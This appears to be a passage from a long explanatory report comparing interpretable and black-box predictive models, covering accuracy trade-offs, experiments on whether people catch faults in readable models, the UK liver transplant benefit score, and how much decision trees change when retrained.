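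*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a far simpler rival entry, a model of just two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, when the best models reached about 74%, and it came first in a test in which data scientists had to predict the model's output from its explanations alone. But when Chen and colleagues tried the same rule-learning method, they got the low AUC in the last row of the table. A model that answers only yes or no can't rank applicants who get the same answer. That would be a serious drawback for a lender that sets interest rates by risk, even if the loss of accuracy looked tolerable.

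Hospitals use a scoring system called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of a seizure. It adds up a few points for patterns in a brain-wave recording (an EEG) and for a history of seizures. A program chose the points using 5,427 recording sessions from three hospitals. In a later comparison, 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.83, and a neural network had an AUC of 0.85. For both models, 97% of the patients rated low-risk had no seizure.

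Doctors can use the card without software, which makes it easier to adopt and to test elsewhere. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on 670 routine recordings, most from patients with suspected seizures or unexplained altered consciousness. The card's developers estimate that using it in every American hospital would save $54 million a year, according to Duke University's *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*.

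Rudin helped develop the CORELS lists, the additive credit model, the methods behind the seizure card and much of the theory, so these are not independent results. But the two-rule credit model came from another team, as did Caruana and colleagues' additive pneumonia model, which was also about as accurate as more complicated methods.

### Where readable models fall behind

Boosted ensembles, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, usually come first in benchmarks on tabular data, and increasingly so do tabular foundation models. These are neural networks pretrained on many other tables, and they can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training. *TabArena* (2025) is a large benchmark with 16 models, 51 real data sets selected from 1,053, and about 25 million training runs. Its scale makes it a useful check on claims based on a few examples. But a hospital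 needs to know how much accuracy a readable model gives up on its own problem, and a ranking can look the same whether the best model leads by a tenth of a point or by five points.

*TabArena* also limits its guidance to cases from the same population as the training data. Tests on such cases count the asthma rule as a correct pattern. A black box that finds more patterns like it will score higher, but some of its lead would disappear, or turn into harm, once doctors acted on the predictions. The measured accuracy gap can therefore overstate what a hospital loses by choosing the readable model.

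The accuracy gap could also be larger than the examples suggest, because each used only about 5,000 to 10,000 records. In the bound that Semenova and colleagues use, the main penalty from noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. A national lender with ten million records therefore has less reason to worry that a flexible model is fitting noise. It could also measure a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which would be too small to detect in the FICO data but would mean 2,000 more mistakes per million applications.

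How random an outcome looks also depends on what data the table records. Whether a pneumonia patient gets worse may look almost random given age and oxygen level, but less so given the chest X-ray. A readable model could match every black box on the same ten columns and still be less accurate than a network that also uses the X-ray. The seizure card has the same limitation, since someone must first turn hours of brain-wave recordings into named patterns.

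Rudin grants that very complicated neural networks dominate on images and text. She attributes this to the lack of noise in such data. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a better model can keep reducing its errors. Another reason is that a single pixel means nothing on its own. A decision tree could split on whether pixel 4,012 is dark, but the result might change if the chair moved an inch to the left, and a reader would learn nothing from the split.

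Rudin and colleagues point to image networks that classify by comparison with known cases and are as accurate as ordinary networks. These may be an improvement for a radiologist who wants to see why a scan looks suspicious. But they are still large networks, and nobody could check one in full as they could check a decision tree that fits on an index card. If "readable" means small enough to check in full, a readable model sometimes has to be less accurate. On tables with meaningful columns, the examples suggest a loss of between zero and about two points, near zero for additive models and near two for very short rules.

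### How large a gap is worth accepting

Suppose a bank decides 100,000 applications a year. It can use a black box that is right 74% of the time or a two-rule model that is right 72% of the time. This is roughly the accuracy gap in the FICO challenge. The two-rule model would make 2,000 more mistakes a year.

Now suppose that either model has a 20% chance of containing a serious fault that tests miss. The fault would affect 5% of applicants and lead to a wrong decision for half of them. If the model is readable, somebody spots the fault 60% of the time and removes it before anyone applies. The expected number of mistakes that reading prevents in a year is

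100,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 300

On these numbers, the bank should choose the black box of the two models. Being able to read the other model would make up for an accuracy gap of up to 0.3 percentage points, but the actual gap is nearly seven times that. The additive model would be much better than either, since it matched the black boxes in the challenge and the bank would avoid the 300 mistakes without losing accuracy.

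The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which favours the black box. Ordinary mistakes are scattered, and someone wrongly refused by one bank may get a loan from another. A fault such as the use of old addresses hurts the same group every time, and a fault like the asthma rule can kill. If the bank counts each mistake caused by a fault as five ordinary ones, the break-even gap rises to 1.5 points. The two-rule model still gives up more than that, but a readable model that gave up one point would then be worth using.

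Being able to read a model can also help people improve its accuracy, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data can't measure. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, and the power company's engineers could comment on the logistic models. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

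A bank can measure the accuracy gap on its own records before it chooses a model, at least for the applicants it accepted, but it can only guess how likely a hidden fault is. The 60% is also a guess, and it assumes that somebody reads the model carefully. If nobody does, that factor is zero, and the bank gains nothing for any accuracy it gives up.

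## Whether people who can read a model check it

The bank's calculation assumed a 60% chance that somebody would spot a serious fault in a readable model. People often do worse than that in experiments, and seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway, and almost always the same predicted price. The experiments varied only whether the model used two of these facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights.

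The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups, one for each combination and one with no model. They practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

People who could see the weights of the two-input model were much better than the other groups at guessing what their model would predict. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs. People with any of the models would have done better on average by copying it.

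The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model made a mistake. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and it ignores whether there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of the two apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. With these weights, the model values it at $638,000 more than a one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, although seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the problem.

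The later experiments changed the setting:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of showing the weights on catching the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harder to catch |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Harder to catch |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harder without the warning, no significant difference with it |

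The effect was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second and fourth, based on a rough conversion from the published test statistics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with numbers, so they paid less attention to the apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit that explanation, since a prior estimate and a warning both direct attention to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

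People still relied on the model when its weights were hidden. On the other trap, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But the effect may not be specific to machines. In the third experiment, about 200 people saw the hidden model's predictions labelled as a human expert's and followed them about as closely.

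### Data scientists and planted faults

People who build models for a living should be better at checking them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP explanations of a boosted ensemble. The researchers had tampered with the data, and they asked questions designed to expose six problems. They gave participants credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a desire to test further.

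| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit today's incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education entered as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employees split among three names for the same category | 1 of 11 |

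The participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. Noticing the first two problems takes only general caution. The other four came from tampering with the inputs, and participants noticed them in 11 of 44 instances, or 25%. If the bank's readers did no better, reading the model would prevent 125 mistakes a year instead of 300.

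The replaced ages resemble the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data, which Caruana and colleagues noticed because of an odd curve. The ages produced a spike at 38, and one participant using the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Caruana co-wrote this study, which makes its unflattering results more credible.

A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and models, but for about half of them the researchers scrambled the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. Respondents given the additive model read the graphs more accurately than those given SHAP and were more sceptical of the model when the names were scrambled, which is some support for readable models. But few people in any group voiced suspicions, and scrambling the names did not significantly change how ready respondents thought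 the model was for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated it more ready than not. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe the scores on any of the three kinds of graph.

Respondents who had more experience or read the graphs more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur (2024) reports that several studies have found practitioners and lay users misusing and over-trusting such tools.

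### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

Some models take much longer to check than others of the same length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people short sets of rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied how long the rules were, how many new concepts they defined and how often conditions recurred.

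Each new concept added about six seconds to the time readers took to answer correctly, and each additional line added about one. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Readers were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a recurring combination had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Programmers usually name recurring combinations to keep their code tidy, so a model that looks well organised to its developer may take an inspector longer to read.

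People had the most trouble judging whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed. In the experiments on length, this took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. An auditor looking for discrimination constantly has to make this kind of judgment.

Longer or more complicated rules did not clearly reduce accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which a caseworker with a queue may not be able to do. The analysis also covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who had already shown they could use such rules.

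### The liver transplant benefit score

British doctors and statisticians had much more at stake with a formula that helps decide who gets a liver. Before 2018, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, transplant centres received offers by region and chose among their own patients by need. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered many livers to a named patient anywhere in the country, usually the one with the highest transplant benefit score:

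score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it

The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme. To predict survival without a transplant, it starts from a survival curve for a reference patient and adjusts it for the facts of the case. For chronic liver disease, the original reference patient was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related disease who had joined the list in 2006.

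Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, a gain of 1,336 days. For those aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 and 1,573 days, a gain of 712, although standard measures of disease severity were the same in both groups. The maximum was five years, or about 1,826 days, so both groups were close to it after a transplant, and the decades a young patient might live beyond that did not count. Anyone reading the definition could have asked about this limit, just as a reader of the American hospital score could have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

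The formula's low ranking of cancer patients was harder to detect by reading it. In the year to March 2019, people with liver cancer made up 21% of the patients in the scheme's records but received 12% of the transplants. In a simulation of the scheme's rules, they ranked first for only 5% of the livers.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how its statisticians came across the problem while updating the score with newer data. The reference curves moved up or down depending on which year of registration they chose, with no consistent pattern. Most patients die, receive a liver or leave the list within two years, so the records contained few deaths after that, yet the formula needed predictions for five years. Because the curves were unreliable, the scores would have been wrong even if every weight in the formula had been sensible.

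The curves also did not match what doctors saw in practice. The statisticians built replacements from published survival figures, and in the simulation they recommended, cancer patients came first for 15% of livers. The new curves did not help young patients. Those aged 17 to 29 received 37 livers in that simulation, compared with 49 in reality, while patients in their sixties received 240 instead of 208. The paper attributed this to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older.

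The statisticians presented these results in November 2021, more than three and a half years after the scheme began. The organisation updated the score in October 2022. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues published *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* in *The Lancet*. They drew public attention to implausible results for some cancer patients and argued for transparent algorithms.

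AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* reports that a patient called Meredith discovered the effect of age by using a calculator app. It also quotes a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, as saying that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh data suggest something slightly weaker, that many younger patients needed extremely severe disease to have a good chance of an offer.

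PSC Support's *NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for peer review of the calculation, a clear public explanation of it, and another look at the weight given to age. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, an official review then recommended a simpler scheme that no longer uses age as an unadjusted input, a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process. In December 2025, nearly eight years after the scheme began, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, whose name also appears on the *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation.

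The scheme was doing well by its main measures, which may be one reason for the delay. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, and survival after transplants did not get worse. Those totals could not show whether the scheme was passing over younger patients or people with cancer.

### Are these fair tests of inspection?

The apartment experiments may not show how well an auditor would check a parole model. They paid people between $1 and $2.50 to price apartments they were not buying, and an auditor has more training and more reason to care. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, other models and other subjects might give different results. The study of data scientists partly addresses this objection, but its participants spent only one session on an unfamiliar model and faced no consequences if they missed something.

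The researchers who ran the apartment experiments also found a flaw by inspecting the model. To design the traps, they looked at the weights and saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which they note would have been much harder with a black box. They were looking for a way to make the model fail, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. An expert who inspects a model before deployment and a loan officer who uses it all day differ in a similar way. The experiments give good reason to doubt that the loan officer will catch a fault in the model, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the expert will.

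The liver case raises a different objection, that a fault which took years to find in an open formula might never have been found in a secret one. This is plausible for the effect of age, because an outsider needed to know the formula to build an accurate calculator. It is less persuasive for the reference curves, because the organisation's own statisticians found that problem and would have had access to a secret formula too.

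AI Snake Oil draws almost the opposite lesson from the app. It calls the inscrutability of algorithmic decisions a myth, because Meredith could see how the score affected her without understanding its internals. A public calculator for a black box would have shown her the same thing. But it would not have explained why the cancer scores were unreliable, and the owner of a secret model can decline to provide one.

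### What checking requires besides readability

Someone checking a model needs something to compare it with. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Participants in the apartment experiments did better when they had a warning to compare with the price. The liver statisticians could compare cancer patients' share of the list with their share of the transplants. An organisation can easily provide such comparisons by asking staff for their own judgement before they see the model's, or by flagging unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend trying both.

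Checking a model also takes two kinds of expertise that one person may not have. A liver specialist can tell that a survival curve looks wrong but may not know that it rests on very few deaths after the second year, while a statistician may know that but not how long such patients usually live. In the survey, data scientists who understood the graphs better were more cautious about using the model, so training people to read a particular model probably helps.

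More readers would help too, though more with some faults than others. If five data scientists each had an independent 4 in 11 chance of noticing the replaced ages, at least one would notice about 90% of the time. For the category with three names, which only one of the 11 noticed, the figure is 38%. Adding readers with the same training does little about faults that all of them tend to miss. Readers also have to be paid for their time, and it is easier to pay for one review before deployment than for a review of every decision afterwards.

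Finally, somebody must be able to refuse the model or change it. The pneumonia researchers could decide not to use their neural networks on patients. NHS Blood and Transplant says that after the liver scheme's monitoring committee discussed the updated score, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in May 2023, less than eight months after the update. But PSC Support complained in September 2025 that other agreed changes had waited more than five years, and called for better computer systems to make such changes.

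## Why a retrained tree can look completely different

When doctors approve a decision tree, they approve the questions it contains that day. Hospitals and lenders usually retrain their models later, because new records arrive and their patients and borrowers change. Côté and Côté note that insurers have to retrain especially often because their contracts are short. The fifth premise of the case for readable models is that the model in use is the one people checked. This premise fails at the first retraining unless the new version closely resembles the old one, and decision trees often change a great deal when retrained.

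### How five patients can change every question

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 pneumonia patients, and its program is choosing the first question for a decision tree. A question about low oxygen misclassifies 20 patients and a question about being 65 or over misclassifies 22, so the program starts with oxygen. The hospital then adds the records of five more patients, all 65 or over with normal oxygen, who got worse. Only the question about age classifies these five correctly.

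| First question | Mistakes among the first 100 | Mistakes among the 5 new patients | Mistakes among all 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen? | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Aged 65 or over? | 22 | 0 | 22 |

When the hospital retrains, the program starts with age. Everything below the first question may change too, because the program picks each later question for the patients who reach that point in the tree. Suppose 40 of the first 100 patients had low oxygen. In the old tree, the second question on that side best separated those 40 people. The new tree instead has a branch for the 55 older patients, of whom perhaps 25 had low oxygen, and the best question for them might be about kidney function. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) attributes much of the variability of trees to this step-by-step growth, since any change near the top affects all the decisions that follow.

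The five patients in this example are unusually one-sided, but when two questions are nearly tied, chance can easily change which one classifies more patients correctly. Only patients for whom the two questions give different predictions affect the comparison. If there are 40 of them among the first 100, the oxygen question classified 21 correctly and the age question classified the other 19 correctly. Suppose these proportions hold for pneumonia patients in general, so that oxygen really is the slightly better question. In a fresh sample of 100 patients, oxygen's expected lead is 2, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 (roughly the square root of 40). Age would come out ahead in about a third of such samples.

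With 10,000 patients, the expected lead is 200 and the standard deviation only 63, so age would come out ahead in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The first question in a large hospital's tree should therefore rarely change when the tree is retrained. But each further level of questions divides the patients again, and after seven levels the groups average about 78 patients. Questions that far down are about as fragile as the first question in a tree trained on few patients.

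Programs that update trees continuously face the same near-ties between candidate questions. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) tracked how the ranking of these questions changed as records were added or deleted. The best question usually moved only a few places, but a program that must use the best question at every point still has to regrow parts of its trees often.

### Many models with nearly the same error

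Breiman (1996) gave the standard account of this behaviour in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*. He calls a model-fitting method unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. His list of unstable methods includes CART, neural networks and choosing a few inputs for a linear formula. Ridge regression, which keeps every input and shrinks the weights, is stable, so a slight change in the data changes its weights only slightly. A tree-growing program can't make a correspondingly small adjustment because it has to choose one question and discard the others.

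Breiman (2001) argues that this happens because many different models have about the same error. These models make up a Rashomon set. He gives the example of choosing 5 inputs out of 30 for a linear formula. There are about 140,000 ways to do it, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He sketches three such formulas, and the first two have no input in common. When so many models have nearly the same error, a slight change in the data can change which one has the lowest, and the new best model can have a very different form. In his experiments, removing a random 2% or 3% of the records could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases.

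This is why better search only partly solves the problem. A program that searches over whole trees still has to return a single tree, and that tree can still change when the data changes. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) tested such a program on trees that predict how long patients will live. It reports that changes to the training data affected the program's trees and greedy ones in similar ways, and that the program's trees were generally only slightly more stable.

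More data may not prevent this either. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), which discusses trees in physics, says that different trees grown from large samples perform equally well. That is reassuring for a physicist who wants good predictions, but less so for a reviewer, because accuracy then gives no reason to keep the tree that somebody has already read.

### Averaging makes trees stable but unreadable

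Breiman (1996) also found a remedy, described in *Bagging Predictors*, which was to grow 50 trees and combine their predictions by vote. He grew each tree on a new data set the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some records appeared several times and about 37% not at all. On seven smaller data sets, voting cut the error rate by 6% to 43%. On breast cancer records, the rate fell from 5.9% to 3.7%.

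Voting works because it turns an abrupt switch into a gradual one. Suppose 28 of the 50 trees start with oxygen and 22 with age. Five new patients might change the split to 23 and 27, but most patients would still get the same majority answer. Voting helps only if the individual models vary. When Breiman tried voting with a stable method, which classifies each case by its nearest neighbour in the data, the error rates did not change.

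Nobody can read the combined model, however. If each of the 50 trees has 20 leaves, the model has 1,000 leaves, and none decides anything by itself. To find out which patients get a warning, a reader has to work out which combinations of leaves add up to at least 26 votes. Breiman said that "what one loses, with the trees, is a simple and interpretable structure". He later gave forests of trees an F for interpretability, on the same scale where he gave single trees an A+.

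Additive models largely avoid this problem because the average of two additive models is another additive model, with each curve halfway between the two original curves. An explainable boosting machine can therefore average over many resamples and still have one curve per input. By contrast, averaging two trees with different first splits produces, at best, a much larger tree.

### Changes in form and changes in answers

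Retraining can change a model's form and its outputs. Structural stability is how little the form changes, and a reader who has approved a tree's questions depends on it. Predictive stability is how little the outputs change, which is what matters to a patient who only wants the same answer as last month.

A retrained tree can give the same answers as before but have a different structure. The small ward tree checks oxygen first and then, if oxygen is low, checks age. After retraining, it might check age first, and then check oxygen only for older patients. Both trees produce a warning only for older patients with low oxygen, but the reasons differ for some patients. A 50-year-old with normal oxygen gets no warning from the first tree because of the oxygen reading, and none from the second because of age.

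In the main experiments of *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026), CART grew a tree from 500 records and then another from 1,000, including the original 500. Suzuki counted how many of the old tree's correct predictions the new one preserved, and separately compared the conditions on the path that each case followed in the two trees. On thyroid records, ordinary retraining preserved so many correct predictions that a method designed to limit change could hardly improve on it. The method still reduced changes in the paths, as it did on all ten data sets.

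A retrained tree can also look almost the same as the old one but change the decisions for many people. Suppose a welfare tree has one question, whether income is below $20,000, and retraining moves the cut-off to $20,500. That is a shift of 0.25% on a scale that runs to $200,000. If 30% of applicants earn $20,300 because that is full-time pay at the local minimum wage, the decisions for all of them change.

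An additive model's curves can also change a lot while its predictions stay nearly the same, because a rise in one curve can cancel out a fall in another for the same people. Côté and Côté saw this when they simulated updates of car insurance models. When a customer's curves barely moved, so did the predicted number of claims, but large changes in the curves did not always change the prediction much.

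On one data set with 163,212 policyholders, an ordinary additive model with smooth curves changed most for the oldest cars, where there were few records. The explainable boosting machine had another source of instability, because some of its terms for pairs of inputs appeared in only one of the two versions. A reader who had approved the first version would find some of those terms missing from the second, or find new ones that nobody had examined. The simplest model, with one weight per numerical input, was the most stable on that data set.

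### Measuring how far apart two trees are

To say how much a tree has changed, someone has to decide what counts as a difference. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, treat a tree as a collection of paths. Each path consists of the values it allows for each input and the answer at its end. The order of the questions along a path is ignored, so "older, then low oxygen" is the same path as "low oxygen, then older". The distance between paths p and q is

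d(p, q) = Σ (|u − u′| + |l − l′|) / (2 × range) + Σ m / c + λ × [different answers]

The first sum runs over the numerical inputs, where u and l are the highest and lowest values that p allows, u′ and l′ are the same limits for q, and the range is the full span of the input. The second sum runs over the categorical inputs, where c is the number of categories and m is the number that exactly one of the two paths allows. The bracket is 1 if the paths end in different answers and 0 if they don't, and λ is the weight given to that difference.

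Suppose two paths are alike except that one covers ages up to 60 and the other ages up to 50, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their distance is

|60 − 50| / (2 × 100) = 0.05

To compare whole trees, a program pairs each path in one tree with a path in the other to minimize the total distance. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds a penalty that grows with the share of each input's range it covers. Finding the best pairing is a well-known problem that a computer can solve quickly.

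The two ward trees with the same answers have three paths each. The path that leads to a warning is identical in both, so that pair adds nothing to the distance. The old path for everyone with normal oxygen pairs with the new path for older patients with normal oxygen. These differ by 0.5 because one of the two age categories appears in only one of them. The remaining pair also differs by 0.5, so the distance between the trees is 1. For trees with at most D levels of questions, the distance is at most 2ᴰ(2D + λ). With two levels and λ set at 4, that is 32, so the distance between the ward trees is about 3% of this bound, even though they give the same answer for every patient.

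The welfare example exposes a weakness in this measure. The two welfare trees score as almost identical because the measure is based on how much of an input's range has changed, not how many people are in that part of the range. Both Suzuki and Côté and Côté average over actual cases instead, which would give more weight to a change that affects many people.

### How much trees change in practice

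Bertsimas and Digalakis applied their measure to six medical data sets, five of them from American hospitals. One covers 930 patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer, some of whose tumours returned within five years. The researchers grew one tree in the ordinary way from half of the data and another from all of it. The first had four levels of questions and used five inputs, while the second had two levels and used two inputs. The distance between them was 11.21% of the maximum, nearly as far as the 12.5% expected when the researchers deliberately shifted a tree's cut-offs by half of their range on average.

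Bertsimas and Digalakis then tried a method that takes stability into account. It grows many trees from resamples of the early data and many others from resamples of the full data. It then measures each later tree's average distance from the early ones and keeps the later trees with the best combinations of accuracy and closeness. On the sarcoma data, the trees it chose before and after the update used the same inputs. One cut-off had moved by about 7% of its range, and the distance between the trees was 0.18%. They expect that a doctor would find this update easier to trust, though they did not ask any doctors.

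Across the six studies, the researchers report a 38% gain in stability for a 4.6% loss of predictive power. The average distance fell from 4.06% of the maximum to 2.51%, and the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.763. These figures compare the most accurate tree their method found with the most stable one. Compared with the tree a hospital would ordinarily use, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC in three of the six studies, so a hospital might lose nothing by switching. The researchers say it "strictly dominates" the ordinary tree, which is too strong for three studies out of six. The most stable trees were also somewhat smaller, with an average of 43.5 nodes instead of 55.9.

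The full collections of trees also show how often the first question stayed the same when the data and the settings varied:

| Study | Patients | Patients with the outcome (approx.) | Most common first question | Share of trees that start with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after spleen injury | 35,954 | 2,190 | Level of consciousness | 100% |
| Balloon treatment for severe bleeding | 10,000 | 3,130 | Pulse rate | 81% |
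| Pacemaker after heart valve replacement | 2,148 | 330 | Existing fault in the heart's wiring | 63% |
| Blood clot after vein treatment | 21,549 | 340 | Share of red cells in the blood | 60% |
| Return of sarcoma | 930 | 150 | Grade of the tumour | 47% |
| Malignant breast tumour | 569 | 210 | Largest perimeter of the cell nuclei | 39% |

The number of patients with the outcome seems to matter more than the total number of patients. The blood clot study has more than 20,000 patients but only about 340 clots, and its first question changed about as often as the one in the heart valve study, which has a tenth as many patients. Having measurements that are close substitutes probably matters too. The breast cancer data include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, so several questions can split the patients in nearly the same way. Even in the spleen study, where the first question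 never changed, one of the two questions below it was about brain injury in 70% of the trees and about age in the other 30%.

An earlier comparison suggests that trees are less stable than other readable models. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) used ten public data sets with between 208 and 581,012 records. For each method, they fitted 50 models to overlapping subsets of the data and checked whether the models used the same inputs. Any two subsets shared about nine tenths of their records. Linear models were the most consistent, and decision trees were among the least. The ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse.

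The comparison is somewhat unfair to trees. Two of the three linear methods normally give every input some weight, so the set of inputs they use can hardly change, even if an important weight shrinks to almost nothing. But the test also does not measure changes in a tree's cut-offs or the order of its questions, so trees may vary even more than it shows. Guidotti and Ruggieri conclude that analysts should carry out a "stability impact assessment", alongside the usual tests of accuracy, before they deploy a readable model.

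### What a reviewer can still rely on

Suppose a bank's auditor reads a decision tree in January, objects to a question about former addresses, and has it removed. If the bank also deletes addresses from its data, the question can't return when the tree is retrained. But most of what the auditor learned won't carry over to the new tree. If the auditor judged that one path treats self-employed applicants reasonably, that judgement applies only to that path, and after retraining in February those applicants may be spread over three others. The new tree might also include a question the auditor hasn't reviewed, about length of time at the current bank, that acts as a proxy for former addresses.

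Staff who use a model learn from experience when its advice is poor, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Suzuki cites a user study in which careless updates made people who worked with a model less productive, even though updates are meant to improve the model.

Retraining also weakens any claim that a tree describes the world. Breiman once grew a tree to find the causes of delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to a group of judges. One of its splits was on whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. He did not comment on this split, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The tree did not show that the district's staff had caused the delays. With slightly different records, the program might have split on the type of case instead, producing a tree that predicted delays about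 as well but gave the judges a different explanation.

Two such trees do not strictly contradict each other, since each correctly shows its own calculations. If district and type of case are related, the two can also carry much of the same information. The contradiction arises when a reader concludes from the first tree that districts matter and from the second that they don't. Rudin concludes more generally that when many different models are equally good, analysts cannot determine which one generated the data.

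A readable tree helps with safety because it shows what the model will do, whether or not it describes the world. But reviewers often judge a path by whether it makes sense to them, and when thousands of trees are equally accurate, some will look sensible by luck. A plausible tree is then weaker evidence that the model has learned something real. A question that comes first in every version, like the one about consciousness in the spleen study, is better evidence than one that comes first in 39% of them. Even a pattern that appears in every version can be a fault, however. The asthma rule reflected a real pattern in the records, so it could well have returned at every retraining.

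### Can people simply read each new version?

An unstable tree remains readable, so the bank can have somebody read it again. This works well for a tree with three questions that a hospital retrains once a year. Instability is not a reason to prefer black boxes either. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data with different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. In the insurance data with 163,212 policyholders, the predictions of XGBoost, a black box, changed more on average than those of any of the readable models, so its owners would have to repeat their checks too.

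Repeating a test takes much less human effort than repeating a reading, because a computer can rerun last month's tests overnight, while a person has to read each new tree. Suppose a careful reader spots 60% of serious faults, and a bank retrains its tree every month. If each tree differs so much from the last that their faults are unrelated, reading only January's tree catches 60% of the faults in one month out of twelve, or 5% over the year. Reading all twelve catches 60%. If the tree had kept the same form all year, the January reading alone would also have caught 60%, since a fault removed then would have stayed out.

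Rereading the tree every month works as a safeguard only if staff read the twelfth tree as carefully as the first, and there is little reason to expect that. When data scientists examined a model for a single session, they noticed only a quarter of the faults that researchers had planted in its inputs. A bank's staff would have to do better than that every month, even though the previous month's tree was usually fine. They also could not save time by reading only the parts that had changed, because a different first question can change the whole tree.

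## Ways to keep a changing model reviewable

A bank that retrains its decision tree every month can hold back each new tree until someone has read it, train successive trees to resemble each other, or have staff read only what has changed. How much these measures help depends on how long a review takes compared with how often the model changes.

If a new version goes live every T days and a review takes R days, the model in use is unreviewed for a share R/T of the time when R is less than T, and all of the time otherwise. This rough calculation does not come from a published study.

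| New version goes live | Time with an unreviewed model, 10-day review | Same, 2-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3% | 1% |
| Every 90 days | 11% | 2% |
| Every 30 days | 33% | 7% |
| Every week | 100% | 29% |

With weekly updates and a ten-day review, the bank has already replaced each version by the time its review ends.

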